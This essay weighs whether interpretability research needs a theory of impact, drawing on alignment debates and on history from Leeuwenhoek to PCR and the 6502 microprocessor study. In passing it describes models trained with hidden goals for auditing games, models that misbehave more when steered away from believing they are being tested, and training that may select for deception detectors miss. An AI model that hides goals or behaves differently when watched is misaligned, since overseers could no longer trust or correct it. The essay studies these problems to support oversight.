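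The argument could still be true. A government that funds hundreds of fields could accept its conclusion for every one of them. But people who defend interpretability this way are usually asking safety researchers to choose it over other safety work, so they need a reason that doesn't also apply to entomology.

Charbel-Raphaël thought such a reason could come only from arguments about the research itself, namely how hard its main problems are and whether the good it might do outweighs the harm. Ngo complained that many of these arguments in the post amounted to not seeing how interpretability could help. He wrote that of course nobody sees how a technique will help until someone has invented it. He is right that failing to see how a field could help is poor evidence that it is useless, but it is no better evidence that the field is useful.

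Ngo argued that interpretability is the best available route to a principled understanding of deep learning, a reason the entomologist can't give for their own research. The commenter who preferred mathematical theory disputed this and offered the neural tangent kernel as an example of such theory. When a network is extremely wide, training changes each weight so little that the output is almost a linear function of those changes. The trained network then behaves like a much simpler method, which predicts the answer for a new example by comparing it with the training examples. The kernel is the formula that measures how similar two examples are.

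The commenter argued that a theory like this replaces "training finds some huge set of weights that happens to work" with a solution that mathematicians can describe cleanly. He thought researchers could then work out separately why such solutions suit the real world, and that this was less of a bottleneck. Ngo thought the connection to the real world was the main difficulty. He did not object to theory in general, and pointed to a paper by Henry Lin, Max Tegmark and David Rolnick that links the success of neural networks to properties of the physical world such as symmetry and locality. The commenter remembered that paper as a series of suggestive analogies with no specific predictions. He also conceded that the kernel could only be a provisional theory, because it leaves out how networks learn features, and listed half a dozen rival theories that try to include this.

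Neither of them settled this scientific disagreement, but evidence could. The Othello result supports Ngo's view, since the kernel gave no reason to expect it. Once someone asks "why interpretability?", the answer depends on comparisons like this one, and the unpredictability of benefits no longer helps either side.

Another commenter accused Ngo of equivocating when he wrote that safety by design comes from understanding what goes on inside networks. The commenter argued that some facts about a network's insides are crucial to its safety, but many more are irrelevant. If so, even researchers with the best method for understanding deep learning must choose what to study, and to choose they need some idea of how the knowledge will be used.

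### Planning backward and planning forward

Ngo's deeper complaint was about the direction in which safety researchers plan. A backward planner starts from the outcome she wants, for example that no company deploys a model that deceives its developers, and asks what would have to happen just before that. Someone would have to detect the deception, which would require a tool that distinguishes a deceptive model's activations from an honest one's. To build that tool, they would need to know how models represent deception. The planner keeps working backward until she reaches a step she can start now.

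Planning of this kind lets other people criticise each link, and it exposes projects that lead nowhere. It also favours direct methods. Charbel-Raphaël objected to Nanda's list partly because he thought people should pursue each sub-objective separately, by whatever method suits it, whereas the list offers one method for twenty of them. But the uncertainties multiply, so a plan with five links that each have a 70 per cent chance of holding has only a 17 per cent chance of succeeding. The plan also leaves out any technique that nobody has invented yet, because a planner can include only the links she can already imagine.

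A forward planner starts with the tools he has. He asks which questions he could soon settle with them, and which of the answers would change his mind about the most other things. He finds out quickly when he is wrong, and he can follow up on surprises. But he can do all this without considering the goal, so he may learn a great deal about something that doesn't matter. The usual illustration is a man who looks for his lost keys under the lamp post because the light is better there. One reader of the DeepMind team's 2025 announcement defended the man, since if the keys are there he'll find them fast. That is a good reason to start there, as long as he eventually looks elsewhere.

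Ngo complains that alignment researchers plan backward too much, but this doesn't imply that anyone should stop asking where research leads.

His later exchange with Rohin Shah shows the same thing. Ngo distinguished research that mainly produces evidence for politicians, engineering that makes models better behaved, and science, which he wanted more of. He wrote that two signs of science are that it could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and that people will know in advance if it works. He named mechanistic interpretability and agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, as almost the only parts of AI safety that seemed robustly good to him. Shah answered that Ngo's "engineering" includes much of what most people call science and can reduce risk substantially.

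Whoever is right, Ngo's second sign is a reason to expect safety benefits. If developers must succeed on the first attempt, knowing beforehand that an alignment method works is very valuable, and this reasoning is a short theory of impact.

### Tasks first, or curiosity with limits

The most detailed attempt to combine curiosity with aims is Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the December 2025 announcement by Nanda's team. For most projects, the team works backward from a theory of how the work could help advanced AI go well. The researchers pick an intermediate goal, which they call a North Star, and then a proxy task on today's models. A proxy task is good enough if succeeding at it would really convince someone that the North Star was closer.

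One North Star is to identify hidden goals in powerful future AI systems, which would help catch a system that is scheming against its developers. In a proxy task for this, some researchers train a model to have a secret goal and others, who don't know what it is, try to find it. The team thinks well of the version that researchers have already run but acknowledges its flaws. The investigators had a training dataset in which a small fraction of the documents were obviously suspicious, so some successful solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search.

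In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) gave two reasons for testing insights on tasks. Researchers fool themselves very easily, so they need an objective task to check whether an insight is true. A true insight may still be useless, so the task also has to resemble something that matters. He said he had learned little in the first half of 2024, when his team worked on improving the scores of sparse autoencoders without asking what anyone could do with them.

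Google DeepMind accepts that people whose goal is to understand networks, rather than to make advanced AI go well, have less need for North Stars and theories of change. On this view, scientists may be able to do without a theory of impact. But Google DeepMind insists that even they must check their insights against objective tasks that could prove them wrong.

The team also allows projects that begin with curiosity, under three rules. One is that researchers should start in a "robustly useful setting", which looks valuable from several points of view and resembles future systems in important ways. Examples are models that reason at length before answering, and real cases of deception in models that people use. Toy models and very small language models don't qualify, because the team thinks it's too easy to end up studying quirks that appear nowhere else. A student could still reverse-engineer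 modular addition in a tiny network, but the team would want an unusually convincing North Star and proxy task.

The second rule is a time limit. The team aims for an aggressive two weeks, pausing every few days to ask what the big idea is and ending with a review, ideally with someone outside the project. Researchers who want to continue without a proxy task should set a new limit, and should extend only once. The third rule is to validate the result with objective evidence that doesn't consist only of interpretability concepts. "This component seems to represent being tested, and it affects the output" is weak evidence. Showing that the model commits blackmail more often when a direction derived from prompts about testing is added would be much stronger.

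In one project that the team supervised, for example, researchers compared a reasoning model with the base model it was trained from. They measured how much the two models' predictions differed at each word and found large differences mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", in which the model goes back over its work. Once such a sentence had begun, the base model could continue it fairly well by itself. The researchers guessed that the extra training had mainly taught the model when to backtrack. To test this, they let the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to tell it when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The team considers this a good exploratory project even though the researchers thought of the task after they had the idea.

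### When a rare large payoff beats a sure small one

Some readers will object that two-week limits sacrifice great discoveries. The Google DeepMind team concedes that they might, since basic science may have a heavier tail of rare, large successes. The team calls the choice a question of "explore-exploit", meaning how much effort to spend looking for something better and how much to spend on what already works.

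A small example shows what the answer depends on. Suppose a team that does task-driven work earns one unit of benefit every fortnight, without fail. It could explore instead. One idea in fifty is good, a good idea is worth $V$ units, and it takes ten fortnights of work to find out whether an idea is good. A patient team gives every idea its full ten fortnights, and on average it earns

$$\frac{0.02 \times V}{10} = 0.002\,V$$

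per fortnight. Exploring therefore beats the sure thing only if a good idea is worth more than 500 units.

Now suppose the team checks each idea after the first fortnight. Half of the good ideas show some promise by then, bad ones never do, and the team drops every idea that shows none. It now spends 1.09 fortnights on the average idea, and one idea in a hundred succeeds. Exploring is worthwhile if a good idea is worth more than 109 units. The team loses half of its good ideas but does far better overall because it tries about nine times as many ideas in the same time.

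Patience becomes the better policy if good ideas start slowly. If only one good idea in twenty shows any sign of promise in the first fortnight, the impatient team needs a good idea to be worth about 1,009 units. The two policies are equally good when roughly one in ten does.

So the heavy tail bears on whether to explore at all, because it raises $V$, but not on whether to impose a time limit. That depends on how promising a great idea looks after two weeks. Ngo's examples of Newton and Darwin suggest that great ideas may look unpromising for years, while the reasoning-model project suggests that some look promising early. Nobody has measured what proportion do so in interpretability, and the team concedes that limits should be longer in areas where feedback is slower, such as designing new architectures.

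The example also leaves out the risk to the patient team. In a hundred fortnights, nearly four years, it tries ten ideas and has an 82 per cent chance of finding nothing. A funder with many teams can accept that risk, but a single researcher might lose her job.

The DeepMind team also claims that curiosity-driven work is over-represented relative to its value. This claim is about the value of adding one more researcher, so it could be true even if exploration is worth more on average, because most explorers may crowd around the same few ideas. But the evidence for it is thin. The team has a "sense" that most people in the field favour curiosity-driven basic science, and admits that it finds it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded.

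### Tests at the end

Jack Lindsey runs a small interpretability team at Anthropic. The team picks an interesting question or an odd behaviour and tries everything, including probes, steering and features, until it understands what is going on. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final validation but not very helpful during the research, and he is wary of focusing on them too much. With his help, Google DeepMind describes this method alongside its own.

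One of his team's projects began with the vague question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character a chatbot plays. The researchers worked for a month or two without a clear goal before finding that the largest pattern of variation in the activations they were studying seemed to measure how much the model was behaving like its usual assistant. They could then test whether holding that value high would make the model harder to manipulate without reducing its abilities. The DeepMind team remarks that the project might not have gone anywhere if they had tried to start from proxy tasks. The team's own two-week limit, with a single extension, might also have ended the project before the discovery.

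In another project, Lindsey's team steered a model away from thinking that it was being tested, and the model then misbehaved more often. An objective task would have been a harmful guide here, because if the researchers had tuned their method to maximise misbehaviour, they could no longer have learned anything about the model from how often it misbehaved.

The DeepMind team attributes Lindsey's success partly to research taste and partly to access. His team is among the first to look inside new frontier models, where there is a lot to stumble upon, so it has less need to fail fast. The DeepMind team doesn't expect this to apply to many of its readers. That's plausible, but it makes the two-week rule advice for people in ordinary circumstances rather than a general truth about research.

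Computer experiments give some support to Lindsey's order of work. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), evolved simulated robots that had to find their way through a maze. One version of the program selected the robots that finished closest to the exit. The other ignored the exit and selected robots that finished in places where few earlier robots had been. In a maze where the direct route led into a dead end, the version that selected for closeness succeeded in 3 of 40 runs, and the version that selected for novelty succeeded in 39. Robots selected for closeness kept getting stuck near the exit, on the wrong side of a wall.

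Stanley and Lehman later argued in a book, *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, that ambitious human achievements are like this too, because the steps towards them seldom resemble them. For instance, people built vacuum tubes long before anyone used them in computers. The analogy with research is loose. Lehman and Stanley could run hundreds of thousands of trials, and they had deliberately built a maze in which distance to the exit was a misleading measure. They also knew what the exit was and used it to recognise success. When they removed part of the outer wall, so that robots could always find somewhere new by wandering off into empty space, the search for novelty nearly always failed as well. The experiments therefore support exploring without a target inside a well-chosen space and checking the results at the end. Both interpretability teams do something close to this, although they disagree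 about how long to wait.

### Whether tasks crowd out understanding

Some researchers who still want to fully understand neural networks reject the idea that their work lacks feedback. Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that ambitious interpretability has good feedback. He thinks open-ended exploration is immensely valuable, but that a field can't stay healthy without good feedback.

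Gao describes two kinds of measurement. To test whether people understand a feature, researchers write an explanation of when it activates, simulate its activations from the explanation alone, and put the simulated values into the model in place of the real ones. To test whether they have found a circuit, they disable or scramble everything the explanation treats as irrelevant. In both cases, a good explanation leaves the model performing as well as before. Every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers use weaker ones and try to make them gradually stricter. Gao concedes that this creates bad incentives, because a stricter test makes a new result look no more impressive than an old one, and he wants the field to reward rigour more.

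The tests can show that an explanation is wrong, which a vivid story about a neuron cannot do. The DeepMind team thinks a perfect score would be wonderful but doubts the value of partial scores, because nobody can say what a higher but still imperfect score allows people to do. The team therefore wants to judge ambitious work by how much it helps with tasks as well. A reader of Gao's post questioned the goal itself, arguing that a model absorbs more of the world's detail than a person's mind can contain. The reader added that if the goal shrinks to answering particular questions more reliably, it is hard to see how it differs from pragmatic interpretability.

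Gao doesn't defend the strong form of the general-science argument, since he expects two benefits that critics can examine. He thinks mechanistic understanding will help people choose between explanations that fit a model's outward behaviour equally well, as a debugger helps a programmer, and will hold up better than today's methods when models change.

Yogesh's *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* raises the opposite worry, that tasks will drive out understanding altogether. Yogesh imagines two scoreboards, one for whether researchers learned something real about how a model works and one for whether their method improved a chosen number. He thinks that anyone who tries to keep both will end up keeping only the second, because an improved number is much easier to see. Interpretability researchers also have to do the extra work of using a model's internals, and then compete with people who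 merely change the prompt. Projects survive by winning this competition, whether or not anyone learned anything from them.

Yogesh's example is Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, announced in May 2026, which train Claude to translate its activations into readable text. The researchers warned that the translator might describe things the activations don't contain, and that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given explanation. Yogesh concludes that the method gives no mechanistic understanding and may mislead people who rely on it for safety.

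The example shows that a tool can be attractive without giving understanding, but not that task metrics caused this or that better science lost out as a result. The DeepMind team has also tried to prevent the collapse he describes. It distinguishes projects that contribute a method, which must beat simple alternatives, from projects that contribute understanding, which need only make surprising predictions that come true. In principle, this keeps Yogesh's first scoreboard, but neither side has data on whether reviewers and managers will keep to the distinction.

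*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a response to Nanda and Gao from the same month, proposes a way to make the two scoreboards agree. Developers would train an AI assistant on a task that it can do well only by learning how another network works, such as predicting what happens when someone alters that network's activations. They would also force the assistant's knowledge through a narrow channel that people can read. In one such system, one part compresses the activations into a short list of concepts, and another answers questions using only that list. Better scores should then require better understanding, but most of that understanding would stay in the assistant, and people would get only what passes through the channel. That might be enough for auditing a model, but it's far from the principles of deep learning that Ngo hopes for.

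### Judging research by the actions it enables

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose a standard for the whole field. They call interpretability research actionable if its insights guide people, in pursuit of goals outside interpretability, to decisions they would not otherwise have made. So an insight doesn't count if developers would have made the same change to a model without it.

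They rate research on two scales. Concreteness is how precisely the researchers specify an action to take, from "could inform safety research" to instructions that someone could follow. Validation is how well they have tested that the action helps, preferably against ordinary methods such as prompting and fine-tuning. Research can score low on both and still matter. Their example is a 2021 study that found that certain layers of a language model work somewhat like a lookup table. It recommended no particular action, but other researchers later used the idea to develop methods for editing facts in a model, and some of those methods score high on both scales.

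This example supports the case for curiosity-driven research, since a funder who ranked projects by actionability in 2021 would have put that study near the bottom. Orgad and colleagues respond that they don't disagree with David Bau, who had argued for such research, and that they want actionability as a yardstick without requiring all research to be actionable, at least immediately. This is reasonable, but when money is short, reviewers who must reject most applications will probably reject those that score badly on actionability. The proposal is also a position paper, with no evidence that fields which adopt such a yardstick go on to have more impact.

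Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) makes the case for asking what thinking, belief and meaning are, even if there's no practical reason to answer. This is a bolder claim than the one Orgad and colleagues attribute to him, that nobody yet knows which techniques will lead to useful insights. Bau tells how Galileo improved the newly invented spyglass and showed the Venetian senators distant ships hours before anyone could see them with the naked eye. The senators doubled his salary. Galileo then pointed the spyglass at the sky, though he had no practical reason to. Bau thinks AI gives people a similar opportunity, because for the first time they have a second example of intelligence and can take it apart.

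A reader objected that Galileo's curiosity was far from idle, because he had long been wrestling with the great questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed, wrote that some questions are more important than others, and edited the essay to explain the dispute over whether the Earth goes round the Sun. The corrected example shows someone who needed no practical aim but had a very clear idea of which scientific question mattered.

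The philosopher and chemist Michael Polanyi made the classic case for letting scientists choose their own questions. In *The Republic of Science* (1962), he compared them to people assembling a jigsaw puzzle, each watching what the others have done and adding the next piece he can see. If one person had to direct everyone, the work could go only as fast as that person. Polanyi also recalled a radio appearance with Bertrand Russell in January 1945, when neither man could think of a technical use for Einstein's theory of relativity. The atomic bomb, which Polanyi considered such a use, followed within months.

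But Polanyi's scientists still answered to their colleagues, who judged their work on its plausibility, scientific value and originality, and gave or withheld jobs and money accordingly. This could work without a theory of impact because scientists in neighbouring fields were competent to judge each other. Interpretability researchers can rely less on such judgement, because the field is young, many of its influential results first appeared as blog posts, and they don't agree on what a good explanation looks like. That is an argument for some kind of objective test, though not for any particular one.

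Donald Stokes's answer to Bush suggests that researchers may not have to choose between understanding and use. In *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997), he replaced the single line from basic to applied research with two separate questions: whether a project seeks fundamental understanding, and whether practical use inspires it. Niels Bohr studied the atom to understand it, without a practical use in mind, Thomas Edison pursued useful inventions without seeking fundamental understanding, and Pasteur pursued both understanding and use.

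Ngo's criteria of depth and quick feedback have little to do with use, and a theory of impact has little to do with depth, so a project can meet both standards. A study of how language models represent goals might, because it addresses a fundamental question about minds and a safety team would want the answer. Stokes showed that research aimed at both understanding and use exists and has often been important, but not that it does better than research like Bohr's, which aimed only at understanding. His work still makes it harder to claim that thinking about use spoils fundamental research.

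### What remains of the three forms

The strong form of the argument, that interpretability needs no theory of impact, fails. By itself it gives no reason to work on interpretability rather than studying beetles, and each of its defenders adds a reason from outside the argument. Ngo appeals to safety by design, and Gao to knowledge that outlasts today's models. Bau comes closest to holding the strong form, but he values understanding for its own sake, which is a reason to do science whether or not it reduces any danger.

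The weak form of the argument, that some research can be justified without a theory of impact, is easy to defend. The DeepMind team agrees that some fraction of the field should follow its curiosity, and Orgad and colleagues call exploratory work imperative. But the weak form doesn't settle which subjects those researchers should study, and it supports theoretical work on very wide networks as much as work on circuits.

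Only the moderate form of the argument is defensible and also favours interpretability. Under it, the field needs a rough reason why understanding networks would make AI safer, and each project needs a possible result that would show the researcher to be wrong. Nobody has to foresee the eventual tool. The student with the tiny network can go ahead if she names the general fact about networks that she expects to find and decides beforehand what would make her stop. It is still unclear whether enough such facts exist and whether interpretability is the way to find them.

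## The comparison with biology

Defenders of interpretability most often look to biology for a reason to expect that trained networks contain facts worth finding. Evolution is a simple process that favours whatever reproduces, yet it has produced intricate organisms. Training is also simple, and it produces networks whose inner workings nobody designed. Biologists have still come to understand much of how the body works, and doctors have used their findings in ways the biologists didn't foresee. If networks are enough like organisms, interpretability researchers can hope for the same.

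Olah has developed the comparison furthest. In *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), he likened interpretability to studying an alien organism, and its researchers to early anatomists, who described organs and veins before they had principles to organise them. He also compared a neuron (a single unit of a network) that responds to several unrelated things to a gene with several unrelated effects. Another parallel was between a circuit for recognising dog heads and gene regulation, since both contain a pattern in which two elements suppress each other so that only one can be active. Olah warned that he was a layman in biology and that readers should treat the analogies with considerable caution.

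At this point Olah was using the comparison to infer a method more than a payoff. He wrote that physics analogies encourage researchers to zoom out, while biological ones suggest looking closely at internal structure. He went further in *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023), the note whose passage on beauty and curiosity Charbel-Raphaël criticised. There he wrote that researchers in such a young field will probably gather more useful insights by following their tastes than by reasoning backward from safety goals. This is close to Ngo's argument, with biology as the model.

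Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) suggest in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that features may be to a model what cells are to a body, although they add that features are less clearly defined than cells. They compare their tool to a microscope. It replaces part of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, with a stand-in built from 30 million features, then graphs which features influenced which others on a particular prompt.

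For example, they asked the model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Texas active between "Dallas" and the answer, "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the real model and activated California features in their place, the model answered "Sacramento". Some findings surprised them. They had expected the model to improvise its rhymes at the end of a line, but in about half of the poems they examined, it activated candidate rhyming words before starting the line.

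*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that its tool gave the researchers satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are all successes. The paper argues that the best measure of a microscope is what people discover with it, and that descriptive work has led to many conceptual breakthroughs in biology. The history of the real microscope is therefore a fair test of the researchers' hopes.

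### Microbes and a heat-loving bacterium

Antonie van Leeuwenhoek, a draper in Delft, made small, powerful lenses and looked through them at nearly everything he could find. In 1676 he wrote to the Royal Society in London about living creatures in water, some so small that they must have been bacteria. In 1876 Robert Koch showed that a bacterium causes anthrax. By then Louis Pasteur had done much of the work that established germ theory, the idea that microbes cause infectious disease, and surgeons had begun to kill microbes in wounds, a benefit that nobody could have promised a funder in 1676.

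At least one person guessed early on what Leeuwenhoek's observations could be used for. In 1720 an English physician, Benjamin Marten, suggested that tiny living creatures cause consumption, now called tuberculosis. He had a theory of impact for microscopy, and he was right, but he couldn't test it. Microscopes gave blurred images at high power, and nobody knew how to grow one kind of microbe apart from the rest. Leeuwenhoek's observations became useful once people had better instruments, methods for isolating microbes, and experiments that could show cause and effect. The case shows that even after someone has guessed an observation's use, it can remain of little use for a very long time if the necessary techniques don't exist.

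People also made large gains against infectious disease without knowing its cause. Edward Jenner vaccinated a boy against smallpox in 1796, and in 1854 John Snow linked a cholera outbreak in London to a water pump by finding out where the victims had lived and got their water. Charbel-Raphaël could cite both as examples of ordinary methods succeeding before scientific understanding did. But for more than eighty years after Jenner, nobody systematically extended his method to other diseases. Knowing that microbes cause disease allowed Pasteur to do so, using microbes he had grown and weakened in his laboratory.

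The heat-loving bacterium is a better case for Ngo. In 1966 the microbiologist Thomas Brock and his student Hudson Freeze collected it from a hot spring in Yellowstone National Park, because Brock wanted to know how anything could live at such temperatures. They described it in 1969 under the name *Thermus aquaticus* and put samples in a public collection. In 1983 Kary Mullis, a chemist at the Californian company Cetus, thought of the polymerase chain reaction, or PCR, a way of copying a chosen stretch of DNA. Each cycle heats the DNA until its two strands separate, then cools it so that an enzyme can build a new partner for each strand. The number of copies can double every cycle, so 30 cycles can turn one molecule into

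$$2^{30} \approx 1.07 \text{ billion}.$$

Cetus first used an enzyme from a gut bacterium, but the heat destroyed it, so someone had to add more in every cycle. Cetus scientists replaced it with the enzyme from Brock's bacterium, which survives the heating, and published the improved method in 1988. A machine could then run all the cycles unattended. Laboratories now use PCR to diagnose infections and identify suspects.

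A theory of impact written in 1966 could not have mentioned PCR, because nobody would think of it for another 17 years. A funder who demanded one would have had to reject Brock or accept an invented answer. However, the people who completed the invention knew they needed a heat-tolerant enzyme and could guess what sort of organism would have one. Curiosity-driven research had already made the enzyme available, and they found it through a directed search. Brock's work was also easy for others to use. Anyone could order the bacterium, and its enzyme copies DNA from any species because all cells store their genes in the same chemical form. There is no similar guarantee that a finding about one neural network will apply to another.

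These two cases show how unforeseen benefits arise but, like Flexner's examples, can't show how often such work turns out to be useful. They suggest that interpretability researchers should publish parts and methods that others can use, as well as descriptions.

### Experiment and theory in biochemistry

According to a listener's account of his talk, Bau has used the history of biochemistry to argue for experiment over theory. In that account, many people in the 1940s and 1950s tried to work out how life works from first principles. The mathematician John von Neumann designed an imaginary machine that could reproduce itself on a grid of cells, and reasoned that hereditary information must be digital so that errors can be corrected, but he got no further. Then Rosalind Franklin, Francis Crick and James Watson used X-ray images of crystals to find the structure of DNA, which explained far more.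 On this account, nearly all progress in biochemistry since then has come from experiments, and the science of neural networks may go the same way.

A critic trained in neuroscience answered that this leaves out the physicist Erwin Schrödinger. In *What Is Life?* (1944), Schrödinger argued that a gene must be very stable, because it passes through many generations almost unchanged, so its atoms must hold together as firmly as those in a crystal. But an ordinary crystal repeats one pattern and can record almost nothing. He concluded that the gene is an "aperiodic crystal", a solid made from a few kinds of part in an order that doesn't repeat. Such a molecule can carry a great deal of information, because a chain of ten parts, each of one of four kinds, has $4^{10}$, or over a million, possible orders. Watson and Crick both credited the book with guiding their search.

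The example shows that theory helped, but Schrödinger relied on experiments too. He took his estimate of the gene's size and stability partly from work by Max Delbrück and colleagues on how often X-rays cause mutations. His argument also left experimenters to find out which molecule genes are made of, at a time when many biologists expected a protein.

The listener who had passed on Bau's remark accepted much of the criticism. He suggested that theory is the bottleneck when a field is young, and that experiment and engineering become the bottleneck as it matures. Biologists now know enough about cancer to expect many separate mechanisms and no single theory. He found AI hard to place. Continuing confusion about basic notions such as agency suggests a young field, but engineers have built impressive systems without much theory. Nobody knows whether intelligence is more like heredity or cancer.

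How useful it is to catalogue a model's features depends partly on whether intelligence is more like heredity or cancer. If it is like heredity, a catalogue will be much more useful to someone who has an idea of what to look for, as Schrödinger did. If it is like cancer, the catalogue may be most of what researchers can get, and they will have to find uses for it one mechanism at a time.

### A microprocessor studied like a brain

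The critic's other evidence was that neuroscientists had collected ever finer data for a century and, in the critic's view, still barely understood the brain. It is hard to tell how much their methods are to blame, because nobody knows the correct explanation of a brain to check the results against. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by trying the methods on a microprocessor, which people already understood.

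Jonas and Kording chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip through a microscope and worked out how all 3,510 of its transistors connect, and a simulator could reproduce the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording had the simulated chip start up three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and treated each game as if it were an animal's behaviour. They knew that a good explanation would describe how the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and moves numbers between small stores called registers and a unit that does arithmetic.

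| What they did | What they found | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled one transistor at a time | 1,565 made no difference and 1,560 stopped every game; some of the rest stopped only one | Transistors perform simple operations such as adding, and none is specific to a game |
| Compared each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few responded strongly to brightness | The examples shown have no direct role in setting it |
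| Averaged activity over regions of the chip | Rhythms that look much like brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Tested whether activity in one region predicts later activity in another | Several real influences, but none from the accumulator to the registers in *Pitfall* | The accumulator, which holds results, does affect the registers |
| Reduced all the activity to six patterns | Patterns that match the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals are real but explain little about how the chip computes |

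Many of these results are true, and some look like publishable neuroscience, but none led to the description that electrical engineering students learn.

This is a serious warning for interpretability because the chip offered nearly everything that makes neural networks easier to study than brains. Olah lists the advantages in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021): researchers can record and alter every value, read the strength of every connection, and study exactly the same network as their colleagues. Jonas and Kording could do the equivalent of all of this with the chip, and the methods they tried still failed.

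*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) applies the lesson to AI. It criticizes both probes and activation patching, in which a researcher copies internal values from one run of a network into another, for only mapping correlations in a system whose design nobody has specified. The criticism is fair for probes. As Olah points out, a probe can find a "dog head detector" in a layer that has none, because the layer already contains detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, which together predict a dog's head very well. Concluding that the layer has such a detector is the same mistake as concluding that a transistor represents pixel brightness.

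The charge is too broad when applied to activation patching, which changes the network and measures the effect. But disabling transistors was also an intervention, so intervening isn't enough. The evidence is stronger when the researcher has to predict more. To find a "Donkey Kong transistor", someone only needs to notice that the game no longer starts. In the Dallas example, the researchers had to predict which wrong answer the model would give. Similarly, if an engineer swapped the number in one of the chip's registers and correctly predicted the new sum, that would be good evidence that she knew what the register was for.

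Jonas and Kording call their work a naive use of the standard methods, and they accept that generalising from a processor to a brain is risky. They think disabling parts would have told them more if the chip had been repeating a single operation instead of starting a whole game. Network researchers can often isolate a single operation by writing prompts that differ in one respect. Jonas and Kording also recommend testing methods on systems that people already understand. Network researchers do a partial version of this when one team trains a hidden goal into a model and another tries to find it.

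### Where networks and organisms differ

Exact access makes claims about networks much easier to test than claims about organisms. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) contrasts networks with weather, brains and economies on this point, and says that people can hold theories about a network to the strictest standard of falsification. Olah uses a method that neuroscientists would like to have, in which he starts with a random image and adjusts it until a chosen neuron responds strongly. Whatever appears in the image is there because it made the neuron respond. Some networks are also small enough to survey by eye. The first visual area of the human brain has about 150 million neurons, while the early layers of InceptionV1 have only about 1,000 distinct ones. Language models are too large to survey this way, as the 30 million features in the Anthropic study show.

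Access to a network's internals helps researchers reject wrong explanations more than it helps them think of right ones. Brains may be easier to interpret than networks in some respects. *The case for radical optimism about interpretability* notes that spreading a computation across the brain uses more energy, which favors keeping each task in one place, and that knowing roughly what a region does helps researchers interpret its neurons. Standard training does not penalize spreading a computation across a network.

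Some defenders also count it as an advantage that people made the networks. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* calls them closed, deterministic systems that we designed and built, and concludes that they should be much easier to understand than organisms. However, people designed only the networks' architecture, not their weights.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call interpretability a "strange science". Neural networks are artificial, unlike cells, and they are mathematical functions, but researchers study them by observation and experiment. Interpretability researchers already have the kind of mathematical description that a physicist looks for, and they make observations to find out what the mathematics does. They are like a biologist who knows every chemical reaction in an animal's cells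 but can't explain why the animal is limping.

Being formal gives interpretability a definite target. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation faithful, for a given set of inputs, to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts at each layer match the network's own. This test would distinguish two programs that give identical answers by different methods. But they also argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if people can understand the algorithms that networks use to handle new cases, which is a conjecture. Their reason for hope is that training data come from a world with regularities, and a network that copes with unfamiliar examples must have captured some of them. They concede that a network may also memorise answers or rely on bundles of faulty rules of thumb. Premise 3 depends on the same conjecture, and access to the weights doesn't show that it's true.

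Another difference is that all known organisms descend from common ancestors, so a discovery in yeast often holds in people. Human anatomy has also hardly changed since doctors began to study it, whereas developers replace models within months. Olah asks readers to imagine a world in which every species had an unrelated anatomy, and biologists seriously studied only humans and a few domestic animals. If networks are like that, interpretability researchers will have to concentrate on a few important models and hope, in his words, that "they stop changing every year".

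Networks might still resemble each other because they reach the same solutions separately, as bats and dolphins did when they evolved echolocation to solve a problem they shared. Olah thinks training may lead different networks to the same features and circuits, which he calls universality. He found units that respond to a boundary between fine and coarse detail in every vision network he had studied. Researchers also found units in CLIP, a network trained on images and text, that respond to one concept in several forms, much like certain neurons in the human brain. Universality requires a closer match than famous examples of convergent evolution such as echolocation, which is a shared ability. Olah says shared features are more like two species independently making the same internal chemical, and shared circuits are more like the same mutation arising twice.

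The evidence from other networks is mixed. Researchers studying how small networks do modular addition found that some place the numbers on a circle and add angles, like the hands of a clock, while others with a different architecture use a method the researchers named the "Pizza" algorithm. Lindsey and colleagues recount that studies of arithmetic in large language models also disagree. One found many separate rules of thumb, and another found several mechanisms, including the clock method. In 2024, Gurnee and others compared five versions of GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting points, and found that just 1 to 5 per cent of the neurons had consistent counterparts across them. This figure may understate the similarity, because superposition lets two networks represent the same feature with different sets of neurons.

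Olah also noticed that larger vision networks sometimes split one detector into several narrower ones, so a catalogue of detectors from a small network may be too coarse for a big one. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) still treats universality as a hypothesis, and warns that findings from toy models may not carry over to large ones. Some features seem to recur widely, especially in vision, but circuits seem to recur less reliably, so researchers who apply a circuit-level finding to a new model should check it again there.

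The last difference is that a language model may behave better when it is being watched, as people and some animals do but bacteria don't. Lindsey's team found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise a test from the wording of the prompt. This strengthens the case for looking inside models, but it also makes the results harder to interpret, since activations recorded during a test show how the model works when it is being tested. If developers penalise a model during training whenever a tool detects deception, they may also select for deception that the tool can't detect, much as doctors who overuse an antibiotic select for resistant bacteria.

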